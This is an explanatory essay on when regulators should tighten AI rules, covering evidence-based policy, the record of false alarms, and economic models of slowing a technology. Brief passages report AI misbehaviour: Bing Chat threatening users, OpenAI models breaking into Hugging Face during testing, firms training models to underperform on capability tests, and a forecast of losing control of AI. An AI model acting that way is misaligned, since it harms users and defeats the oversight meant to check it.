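Requiring strong evidence before tightening is reasonable only if evidence of real dangers will eventually reach the regulator. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives several reasons to doubt that it will. Companies choose what to publish. After Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, and many receive money from the companies that regulation would affect.

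A good safety record can be misleading too. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues consider those successes one reason engineers neglected warnings. A spacecraft with a 1 in 20 chance of disaster on each flight would complete nine flights safely about 63 percent of the time.

Some evidence is never written down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about engineers who email reports of possible design faults, because an opposing lawyer could use the emails in court. A regulator who waits for written evidence of danger may be waiting for documents that the company's lawyers have told staff not to produce.

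Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have used demands for more evidence to delay regulation, citing tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped with the company's campaign, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". They see a similar warning sign in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. Five of its 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta and co-founders of several AI companies, had business ties that the article did not disclose. The article later added a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them.

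The history is a good reason to ask who is calling for more evidence, but it can't show that they are wrong. Opponents of the warning labels the United States put on the sweetener saccharin in 1977 could also have demanded more evidence, and scientists now generally agree that saccharin does not cause cancer in humans. Bias may also lead companies to understate the dangers of their own models while leading people who make forecasts about AI to overstate them.

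The most useful part of the reply is its distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. They think uncertainty is a reason to adopt process rules, since these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for process regulation, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully met nine of the 15 in February 2025, while the United Kingdom and the United States had each met one, by having a government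 AI institute.

The 5 percent threshold provides a check on this argument. An official who puts the risk at 3 percent would do nothing. Suppose a law then requires the company to run the test described earlier, which gives an alarming result 80 percent of the time when the danger is real and 20 percent when it is not. An alarm would raise the estimate to 11 percent, and the official would tighten. Alarms would come in about 22 percent of cases, so the expected cost of tightening is 2.2, and the expected harm averted is 0.03 × 0.8 × 200, or 4.8. The test is therefore worth having if it costs less than 2.6 and the official would act on the result, even though the official had no grounds for restricting anything beforehand.

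Process rules do burden companies. Casper and colleagues answer that several leading developers have already promised to carry out the most burdensome steps, such as risk assessments. This is a fair answer for those companies but a weaker one for smaller companies that have made no such promises. Some of the 15 goals also go beyond paperwork. One would let courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, which could expose it to large claims. A required outside assessment before release can also delay a model, just as a ban would.

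Another objection is that reporting rules lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not be protected from information. Still, more testing produces more false alarms as well as real ones, and officials may not weigh them well. The companies would also write most of the reports. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence people submit in comments on proposed American AI rules, discusses the problem of information capture. This happens when companies gain control over a regulator's decisions through the volume and technical complexity of what they supply. Requiring more documents could make this worse unless the regulator has staff who can check them.

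The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also favoured transparency, reports of harm after release and a register of capable models, though they wanted more study of what companies should disclose. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, supports "evidence-seeking policies". Bommasani and colleagues also proposed a blueprint that would match possible future conditions to policy responses. The news site Transformer found it strikingly similar to if-then commitments, which are promises to adopt specific safeguards if a model shows a specific ability.

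They still disagree about restrictions and about what should count as evidence for imposing them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned after his veto, accepts modelling, simulations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, as well as harm that has already happened. By that standard, a break-in to a mock network is evidence about real networks. Anyone who accepts only observed harm could not act on the official's file until a real attack had happened, such as one on a hospital.

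### The 88 alleged false alarms

If regulators often tightened rules over dangers that were not real, the record should contain many examples. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched health and environmental regulation for them in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Hansen and Tickner later gave a fuller account in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, an EU body. The precautionary principle is the idea that regulators may act against a suspected danger before science has established it.

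The researchers searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation or a needless scare, most of them from a few books critical of regulation. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had suspected a risk and taken measures against it, and later evidence had shown with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the activity did not pose that risk. To judge the evidence, they relied on reviews by international scientific bodies where these existed, then on national reviews, then on journal articles. Four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

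| What the case turned out to be | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| An alarm that never led to regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| A risk that critics had defined too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| A trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| A confirmed false alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

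Besides the saccharin labels, the confirmed cases were three American decisions. One was to plant extra maize in 1971 against a crop disease that returned less severely than officials feared. Another was to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu in 1976. The third was to hold back approval of food irradiation, which kills germs with radiation.

The swine flu case shows how a reasonable decision can turn out badly. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the 1918 pandemic virus, and one died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million for vaccines. The 1968 pandemic had cost the country about $3.9 billion and the 1957 one $7 billion. If we guess that vaccination would have prevented half of such a loss, the vaccines were worth their cost if the chance of a pandemic was at least 4 to 7 percent. The programme eventually cost about $225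 million, including lawsuits, which would raise that threshold to 6 to 12 percent. Experts at the time had several reasons to think the chance was higher than that.

Officials handled the programme less well once it was under way. A British team gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed only minor symptoms, and concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely. One adviser had already suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an outbreak, but the advisory committee never properly discussed this. The government vaccinated 40 million people before reports linked the vaccine to a rare nerve disease, with 107 reported cases and six deaths by mid-December. The pandemic never came. Storing the vaccine would have cost nearly as much as vaccinating people, but it would have exposed nobody to the side effects.

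Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, and that fear of them should not prevent precaution. Their count supports a weaker conclusion. Their definition makes false alarms hard to confirm, because scientists can rarely prove that something is harmless. They note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had put only one substance in its category of "probably not" carcinogenic. This difficulty is probably part of why 32 cases remain undecided. Without the undecided cases and the unregulated alarms, 4 of 45 cases (9 percent) are false alarms. If every undecided case proved to be a false alarm, the total would be 36 of 77 (47 percent).

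Hansen and Tickner leave out alarms that never led to regulation. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but such alarms can still do harm, as the MMR scare did when fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. Some of the study's other classifications are debatable. It rejects the claim that fear of accidents needlessly stopped nuclear construction in the United States, because power companies had already delayed most of their projects for financial reasons before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. A critic could answer that whatever part fear did play led to more coal burning. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

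The 88 cases are also ones that critics chose to complain about, not a sample of all precautionary rules, so the results are better evidence of the critics' accuracy than of how often regulators go wrong. The study didn't count missed warnings in the same way, so it can't show which error is more common.

Regulators who acted whenever p reached 17 percent would be wrong 83 times in 100, far more often than these cases suggest. Part of the gap may come from false alarms that nobody could confirm. Another likely reason is that health and environmental agencies usually wait for much stronger evidence than 17 percent. Hansen and Tickner think decisions in these fields have focused on avoiding false alarms, which would make missed warnings more likely. If so, the small number of confirmed false alarms is weak evidence of what would happen if AI regulators adopted a 5 percent bar.

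The comparison with AI has other limits. Scientists can study saccharin for decades, but developers replace frontier models within months, so nobody may ever find out whether an old model was as dangerous as it seemed. Alternatives limited the harm from some false alarms, as when better factory hygiene partly replaced food irradiation, but a company whose only new model is on hold may have nothing comparable to sell. On the other hand, a chemical usually does its damage slowly enough for regulators to react, and a model that can attack computer networks might not.

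### The costs of acting too early

Early rules aimed at the wrong thing can be expensive even when the danger is real. The policy writer Anton Leicht argued this in *A Moving Target* in mid-2025, just after the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. His first example is the EU's AI Act. Its drafters added rules for general-purpose models late, including a threshold based on the computing power used in training. Developers then began to get better results by letting a model compute for longer while it answers a question, so training compute became a poorer guide to what a model can do. Leicht thinks SB 1047 would have had the same problem.

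Leicht doubts that regulators can see such changes coming. Spending on chips reveals little, because the same chips can serve many purposes, and research breakthroughs sometimes become public only when already in a product. Effects on jobs or economic growth are easier to observe, but they may appear too late if a new method improves models suddenly.

Leicht's argument is about r, the share of the harm that a rule would avert. A rule that would avert half the harm if it covered the right models may avert only a tenth if it covers the wrong ones, which raises the threshold from 5 percent to 25 percent. The official should therefore ask how the proposed measure would work on next year's models as well as how dangerous this one is. The objection is weaker against delaying one particular model, because the official knows which model the order would cover.

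Poor targeting affects reporting rules too, because a computing threshold can miss a dangerous model, and the regulator then never receives the report it needed. Casper and colleagues defend computing thresholds for process rules on the ground that the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork, but this does not account for missed models.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* uses the internet to argue that early design choices shape a technology for a long time. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, reviewed a draft in March 2025 and rejected its claim that governments had missed a chance to make the internet secure in the 1970s. Personal computers hardly existed then, and the group thinks regulators would have guessed wrong about most of the problems and telephone companies would have used the rules to protect their revenue. It accepts anticipatory action only when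 regulators look no more than three or four years ahead. That is a serious objection to long-range planning, but the official's decision concerns a model due for release within weeks.

A restriction can also hold back a technology that later proves essential. The American government once limited exports of encryption software, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them, because it feared that criminals would use it. It opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan cite this case in arguing that governments should not restrict new technologies by default. They also expect AI restrictions to escalate, because other developers can match a leading model's abilities within months. Limiting one company's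 release would therefore cause only a short delay, and a government that wanted a longer one would have to control open-weight models and then perhaps research itself.

*AI as Normal Technology* adds that limiting who can have powerful AI may increase some risks, because it concentrates the technology in a few companies and creates single points of failure. If that is right, r is negative, and no value of p would justify the restriction. This argument is strongest against permanent licensing. A delay of a few weeks while hospitals repair their software would do little to concentrate the market, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that early testing could give defenders time to prepare.

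Leicht calls the moratorium bad policy, because a government might suddenly need to act, and he supports transparency rules, which stay useful whatever technical methods developers adopt. But he thinks these rules are too small for the problem, and that politicians gain little by warning of an enormous danger and then proposing such modest measures. He thinks laws that take effect only when a model reaches some level of ability are no easier to get right. Companies can't be sure whether a law covers them if its condition is vague, and they have a reason to train a model to do badly on the test if the condition is precise.

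The European experience gives some support to both sides. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident fits poorly, as Leicht would expect of a law whose target changed while legislators were writing it. But if they had waited until they were sure what to regulate, the AI Office might have had no power to ask about the Hugging Face break-in.

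## Economic models of when to slow a technology

Several economists have modelled an option that the threshold C/(rH) leaves out, slowing a technology for a while and then deciding again. Their advice depends mostly on how people find out whether a technology is dangerous. Under learning by waiting, danger comes to light as time passes, even if the technology's use doesn't expand, so a delay gives the official information. A delay may teach the official nothing under learning by doing, where people find out only by building and using more of the technology.

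Much of this work responds to a 2023 open letter whose signatories called on AI laboratories to pause training for at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model.

### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, asked whether slowing a promising technology could ever make sense. In their model, each of many sectors starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may be dangerous, in which case a disaster will strike at an unknown date, after which every sector still using it suffers damage each year. Some sectors can then go back to the old technology, but others are stuck. Their example is secondary schools, which might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

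Nobody knows at the start whether the technology is dangerous. If it is, a disaster has the same chance of happening each year, so every year without one is slight evidence of safety. Suppose that chance is 5 percent and an official initially puts the probability that the technology is dangerous at 20 percent. After one year without a disaster, the estimate falls to 19.2 percent. After ten years it is 13 percent, and after twenty it is 8 percent. The number of sectors using the technology does not affect how fast the official learns.

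Sectors should therefore switch gradually, starting with those that have the least damage to fear. A sector should use the new technology if its damage is below a threshold L:

L = α + (ρ − gN) × [(α − e^(−q)) ÷ (μλη) − e^(−q) ÷ (ρ − gO)]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| α | How productive the new technology is in a sector, per unit of its quality | 1 |
| ρ | The rate at which society discounts the future | 5 percent a year |
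| gO | Growth in the old technology's quality | 1 percent a year |
| gN | Growth in the new technology's quality | 3 percent a year |
| μ | The current probability that the technology is dangerous | 20 percent |
| λ | The rate at which the disaster arrives if the technology is dangerous | 5 percent a year |
| η | The chance that a sector using the technology is stuck with it when disaster strikes | 50 percent |
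| q | The quality gap, defined so that e^(−q) is the old technology's quality divided by the new one's | e^(−q) = 0.8 |

Damage and output are both multiples of the new technology's quality. Since α is 1, a damage of 1.4 means that the yearly harm in a sector is 1.4 times what the sector produces with the new technology. With the values in the table,

L = 1 + 0.02 × (0.2 ÷ 0.005 − 0.8 ÷ 0.04) = 1 + 0.02 × (40 − 20) = 1.4

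If damages are spread evenly between 1 and 2, 40 percent of sectors fall below the threshold and should use the new technology.

In a sector that gains nothing on balance from adopting the new technology, the yearly benefit equals the expected loss from a disaster. For example, a sector might produce 1 a year with the new technology instead of 0.8 with the old, a gain of 0.2. If a disaster happens and the sector is stuck with the new technology, it loses everything the old one would have produced. An income that grows at 1 percent, discounted at 5 percent, is worth its yearly amount divided by 0.04, so this loss is 0.8 ÷ 0.04, or 20. The sector also causes damage of 1.4 a year while producing 1, a net harm of 0.4 that grows at 3 percent and amounts to 0.4 ÷ 0.02, or another 20. The chance of all this in any one year is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5 percent, so the expected loss is 0.5 percent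 of 40, or 0.2, the same as the gain.

If the new technology improves by 4 percent a year instead of 3, L falls to 1.2 in the model and only 20 percent of sectors should use the technology, though during a boom most people would take faster improvement as a reason to hurry. The gain this year is still 0.2, because faster improvement doesn't make the technology any better today. But the net harm in a stuck sector now grows at 4 percent, so it is worth 0.4 ÷ 0.01, or 40, and the expected loss rises from 0.2 to 0.3 a year.

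Delay also sacrifices little in this model. The technology keeps improving while a sector waits, so a sector that adopts it five years late gets the better version and misses only five years of gains. Those gains are small compared with the decades of growth that follow, and faster growth makes them relatively smaller. A higher reward therefore strengthens the case for adopting the technology safely rather than early.

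This result depends on conditions that may not hold for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) includes a version of the model in which damage is a fixed amount, regardless of the technology's abilities. In that version, faster growth justifies faster adoption, and adoption is much quicker overall. The same reversal occurs in sectors where the damage is smaller than the output. Acemoglu and Lensman think most of the feared harms from AI do grow with its abilities, since a better model writes better disinformation. That seems right for hacking too, although a better model may also help defenders find security flaws first.

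A more doubtful assumption is that the technology improves at the same rate however few sectors use it. AI companies fund research partly with money from customers and from investors who expect more customers. If restricting use also slowed research, new versions would arrive later, and the model would underestimate the losses from delay.

In the model, a warning sign need not be strong to justify a regulator sharply limiting use of the technology. Suppose the sign raises μ from 20 to 30 percent. L falls to about 1.13, and the share of sectors that should use the technology drops from 40 percent to about 13 percent. In this example, no sector should use the technology once μ reaches 40 percent, and the alarming test result described earlier would raise μ from 20 to 50 percent.

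It would take almost 11 years without another warning sign for the estimate to fall from 30 percent back to 20. Adoption could return to 40 percent sooner, after about three and a half years, because the technology's lead keeps growing. Without the warning sign, it would have reached 80 percent by then.

Cutting adoption from 40 percent to 13 percent would be harder in practice than in the model. The model assumes that a sector can drop the new technology at any time before the disaster, but a real regulator would have to tell two-thirds of the technology's users to stop. Freezing adoption at its current level might be the most that any government could manage.

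Left to themselves, companies would adopt a new technology too quickly because some of the damage falls on other people. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with firms that bear only the square root of the social damage, so a firm in a sector with damage of 1.96 takes only 1.4 into account. In their example, 96 percent of sectors would switch to the new technology without regulation, when the ideal is 40 percent. After the warning sign, 28 percent would still use it, about twice as many as should.

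A tax on use could close the gap if the government could set a separate rate for each sector, and each rate would have to rise by half if μ rose from 20 to 30 percent. A uniform tax slows every sector but can't change which ones adopt first. That is a problem if the firms with the least to lose would also do the most harm to others. Acemoglu and Lensman instead propose a "regulatory sandbox," in which low-damage sectors adopt when they choose and high-damage sectors must wait until a set date. They see a similar idea in the EU AI Act's stricter treatment of high-risk uses.

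Acemoglu and Lensman's argument applies well to harms that come from how a sector uses AI, such as a hospital relying on a bad diagnostic tool. It applies less well to the evidence in the official's file, because keeping a model out of hospitals does not stop a criminal from using it to attack one, and the model's abilities grow at rate gN whether or not any sector adopts it. The argument therefore supports restricting risky uses, or holding back a release, better than it supports stopping research.

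In their numerical illustration, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points faster than the old one, and almost 60 if it grows 1.8 points faster. They assume a 20 percent initial probability of danger, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and damages of one to five times a sector's output. They call the paper a first attempt and ask readers to interpret it with caution.

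### Learning by doing

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans objects to the idea that society learns about AI's harms at the same speed whether or not anyone uses it. He calls this "lab learning". It works for drugs or building materials, which behave much the same in a test as in the world, but it works badly where the harm depends on how people respond. Laboratory tests showing that a chatbot writes good essays can't show whether pupils will lose interest in school or find new ways to learn.

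Gans's own model has two periods. In the first, the regulator chooses how widely people may use AI, anywhere from nobody to everybody. If AI is harmful, the chance that the harm is discovered by the end of the period equals the share of people using it, so the regulator learns nothing if nobody uses AI and finds out for certain whether it is harmful if everybody does. The regulator can act on what it has learned in the second period.

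Suppose that full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, that the damage is 4 if AI turns out to be harmful, and that the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. A regulator who puts the probability of harm at 30 percent expects a loss of 0.2 in the first period, since 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. If there were only one period, the regulator should not allow AI. But first-period use shows whether AI is harmful, and the regulator can stop it if it is. There is a 70 percent chance that it is safe and brings a benefit of 1 in the second period, which adds 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The total is 0.43, so the regulator should allow AI at once. Waiting for evidence first would not work, because the evidence comes only from use.

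This depends on being able to stop. If use is irreversible, everyone who adopts AI in the first period is stuck with it in the second, and the regulator has a reason to start smaller. Gans's payoffs, with the numbers above, give the following levels of use in the first period:

| Probability of harm | No chance to learn | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
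| 10 percent | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
| 20 percent | Everyone | Everyone | 69 percent |
| 27 percent | Nobody | Everyone | 45 percent |
| 35 percent | Nobody | Everyone | Nobody |
| 45 percent | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

In the reversible case, the limit is about 39 percent. (The formula printed in the January 2024 manuscript has a minus sign where these payoffs give a plus, and would put the limit at 61 percent.) In the irreversible case, an optimistic regulator, who would have let everyone use AI, becomes more careful because there is something to learn first. A pessimistic regulator, who would have let nobody use it, may permit some use to learn more.

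The right response to a warning sign therefore depends on whether the regulator can reverse course. If the sign raises the probability of harm from 20 to 35 percent and use is reversible, adoption should not change, and the case for monitoring actual use becomes stronger. If use is irreversible, the same sign should cut adoption from 69 percent to zero. A regulator has to ask whether use would reveal the harm and whether anyone could undo that use afterwards.

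In the official's case, both answers favour delay. The company found the dangerous ability on a mock network, so a laboratory can detect at least part of this harm. If the model's weights are to be open, nobody can reverse the release. Gans's argument is more persuasive about jobs, schooling and misinformation, the harms he mainly has in mind. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of the paper for general readers, likewise accepts that more reliable laboratory tests would be valuable where a release is irreversible.

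Very large harms also weaken the case for learning by doing. If the damage were 100 instead of 4, full use would be worth the risk only when the probability of harm was below about 2 percent, even if the regulator could stop that use after one period. Laboratory tests and real use are also less separate than the economic model assumes. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, so building and testing an AI system can do harm before its release.

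A limited trial is a compromise between releasing an AI system and holding it back. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release the system to everyone or withdraw it. They prefer this to a tax on the harm AI causes, because developers and regulators disagree about the risks and a regulator can't observe what a developer expects. A developer that is sure its model is harmless expects to pay no tax, so the tax won't slow it down. For the official, a trial could mean letting the company offer the model to a small number of vetted customers while hospitals and power companies fix the weaknesses the model finds.

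Gans adds that preparing for harm changes the value of learning about it. A government that has paid for better cyber-security has less to lose if AI proves harmful, so it has less need to hurry adoption to find out whether it is. He also wants governments to fund alternative ways of building AI. Otherwise, there may be no safer design to switch to when a harm appears, as happened with nuclear reactors whose designs followed military needs.

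### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that decides each year how far to scale up a technology and can never scale back down. The technology is either good or bad for society, and evidence of which it is may come from scaling, from the passage of time, or only from the two together, as when a side effect appears only after years of use. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, and probably more. It is more willing to gamble than society would be, because it cares too little about the harm or gains too much from success.

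In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or how much risk it is willing to take. She can use taxes, subsidies, bans or any combination, and can base them on everything the company has done so far. They look for the policy with the best worst case for society, across everything the company might know or want.

Koh and Sanguanmoo describe a policy they call an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast she would scale up the technology if she controlled it herself and had only her own information. She sets that path as the limit, raises it or holds it as news arrives, and does not intervene while the company stays below it.

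For example, suppose a technology can be at level 0, 1 or 2. Each level adds 1 a year to society's welfare if the technology is safe and subtracts 3 a year if it is dangerous. The probability that it is dangerous is 20 percent. Society learns whether it is dangerous after a year at level 1 or 2, but not after a year at level 0. There are two years, and payoffs in the second are multiplied by 0.9.

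- Starting at level 2 is worth 0.4 in each year, or 0.76 in total.
- Staying at level 0 and then going to level 2 is worth 0.36.
- Starting at level 1, then going to level 2 if the technology is safe and staying at level 1 if it is not, is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.1.

The regulator should therefore set the limit at level 1 and decide on level 2 after a year. Without the limit, a company that bore only a third of the harm would go straight to level 2.

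Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no other policy gives a better guarantee. The company might know nothing the regulator doesn't, and then she can't do better than her own preferred path, so no policy can guarantee more. It is harder to show that the company's private information never makes the outcome under the limit worse than that. If the company privately learns that the technology is dangerous, it will stop below the limit to avoid its own share of the harm. Whenever the company wants to hold back, society wants it to as well, because the company is more eager to continue than society is. If it privately learns that the technology is safe, the limit delays it by a year and society gives up some benefit, but the result is still no worse than the regulator's own path.

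The second theorem is about whether the regulator will keep her word. If she had promised a permanent limit at level 1, a year of good news would make her want to break the promise, and companies would lobby her to do it. If she had promised to allow level 2 after one year whatever happened, bad news would make her want to break that promise instead. The adaptive limit needs no binding commitment, because at every date it is what she would choose with the information she has then. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, it is the only policy with this property that also gives the best guarantee. A policy that rewarded the company for pushing up to the limit, for example, would discourage it from stopping when it had private bad news, and the regulator would later do better by dropping the reward.

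In the small example, a warning sign that raised the probability of danger from 20 to 30 percent would leave the first year's limit at level 1. If the probability rose above about 33 percent, the limit should be zero. If the sign came after the company had reached level 1, the regulator could refuse to let it go further but could not take it back to zero. The sign is much more useful if it arrives before the technology scales up, which is another reason to want early reports from inside companies.

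There are three large gaps between the theorem and a working rule. First, a regulator needs some measure of a technology's level, and Leicht's objection that training compute has become a poor guide to ability fully applies here. Second, she has to find out when a company exceeds the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo say that where to set the limits, who decides and how to monitor them remain open questions. Finally, the second theorem assumes that the regulator's aims do not change. She may need a promise to help her resist pressure from others, even if she may not need one to resist her own temptations, since Callander models politics as a race between policymakers and the interest group that a new technology creates. Some recent bills would cap the rate of AI progress, and they would face the same pressure.

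Koh and Sanguanmoo do not claim that a limit is due now. They wrote in June 2026 that the pause proposed in 2023 seems premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. By their argument, the break-in at Hugging Face a month later should be considered in deciding where to set the limit, though it does not by itself show that the limit should be low.

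### Risk, price and rivals

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society is neutral about risk, so a loss of 20 in a disaster matters as much as a gain of 20 in ordinary times, though most people would disagree. In the worked example, a regulator who gave losses in a disaster one and a half times the weight of ordinary gains would let 13 percent of sectors use the technology instead of 40, the same cut that the warning sign caused. At twice the weight, she would let no sectors use it. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that attitudes to risk matter, citing work by the economist Charles Jones that shows how strongly the right choice depends on them.

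The discount rate has as much influence. If ρ were 4 percent instead of 5, the 40 percent would again fall to 13. Two officials could agree on all the evidence about a model and still want very different rules because one cares more about the distant future. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* also measures all damage in units of output, so enough extra production can make up for any harm. That is reasonable for fraud or lost data but leads to strange results for human extinction. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), for example, quick gains from faster growth may outweigh the loss from extinction under positive discounting, even when extinction is certain to come eventually. A regulator facing that kind of harm has reason to distrust any calculation that measures it in output, including one that favours caution.

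Gans's model and Acemoglu and Lensman's model also assume one regulator with authority over everyone. Gans notes that countries can learn from each other's experience with AI. Each country then has a reason to let others take the risks, so the world as a whole may learn too little. But a country that restricts a technology can still learn about it by watching its neighbours use it.

Rivalry between firms makes the problem harder. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews earlier models in which the value of arriving first weakens the incentive to be safe. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can each race, slow down or pause while safety research advances at a fixed speed. When the leading firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both race if this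 risk is low and hold back without government intervention if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do.

A credible warning sign may slow companies by itself, by convincing all of them that the shared risk is higher than they thought. A regulator who receives one could do some good just by making sure that every leading developer knows about it. But the firms in the model lose only their own profits in a disaster, so they may not hold back until the risk is well above the level at which the public would want them to. Hidden abilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices.

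*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, models two firms that would each stop if the other did. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would prefer a pause if all their competitors joined it. In the model, such firms stop in time if each can immediately see what the other is doing. If news of a stop travels too slowly, or if each firm is too doubtful that its rival is rational, there are outcomes in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the model may also describe the United States and China. If a single regulator tightens its rules after a warning sign, the effect therefore depends on whether rivals can verify the change and whether they slow down too.

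If other countries don't slow down too, a regulator can delay for only a limited time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) puts the longest pause before a follower overtakes the leader at about 12 months. The calculation assumes that the follower is six months behind and would take a year to catch up, so the figure is less of a finding than it looks. Still, regulators need an estimate of this kind. The 40-year adoption path in Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration assumes that no other country will move ahead in the meantime.

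How a laboratory uses a delay matters as much as how long the delay lasts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of having a model in the world, which builds up month by month, from the danger of building a stronger one. A pause temporarily stops the second danger but not the first. If the current model carried a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each month, a year's pause would still carry a risk of about 11 percent. Slowing down without pausing can even increase the total risk, since it spreads the same progress over more months of exposure. The extra time is worthwhile only if the laboratory uses it for safety research that makes later models less dangerous.

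Gan tests this on a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. At full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance that people lose control of it. A regulator wants to keep the risk to about 1 percent a month and can delay by at most 12 months before a rival catches up. Keeping the risk that low would take at least 17 months of a laboratory's entire computing power, out of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could stay within both limits.

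One policy that can meet them is to spend the delay on safety research and then follow the original development path. Computing power keeps growing during the delay, so the laboratory can later follow that path with a smaller share of its computing power and put more into safety. In the scenario, a cautious version of this policy cuts the risk from 75 percent to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. A pause in which the laboratory only served customers would add no protection. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

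## Why tightening gets harder as the industry grows

Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit works only if the regulator can still enforce it when the evidence comes in, which is far from certain during a boom. As an industry grows, more people own its shares, work for it or build things for it, and it has more money to spend on elections. A year from now, an official could have much better evidence about a dangerous model, but the minister might face too much political opposition to act on it.

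### What investors reward

The value of AI companies depends largely on the expectation that models will keep improving and that there will be enough computers to run them. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and the sales were expected to raise billions of dollars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Anthropic has since gone public. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that the industry is also investing hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres and other infrastructure. A minister who slows the industry down has to answer to builders and power companies as well as shareholders.

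Share prices react quickly to the prospect of tighter rules. On 5 November 2026, two days after the Democrats won control of Congress, the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5 percent, its biggest one-day fall since April 2025, according to Financial Express' *$1 trillion tech wipeout*. The seven biggest technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value, including over $440 billion at the chipmaker Nvidia. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks* (2026) linked the fall to worries that the Democratic victory would slow data centre construction. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put about 30 percent of the US capacity due to open in 2028 at risk.

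Politics was not investors' only concern. On 4 November, when the election result was already known, the Nasdaq had risen 1.44 percent. Investors also doubted whether companies could finance all the planned data centres and whether the spending would pay off. A group of AI shares that Goldman Sachs tracks had dropped 15 percent in October, before the election, according to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. Revell's *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (2026) reports that analysts still expected AI investment to stay strong in 2027. When AI executives called for a slowdown in September, the Nasdaq fell by 147 points, or less than 1 percent, the following Monday, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026).

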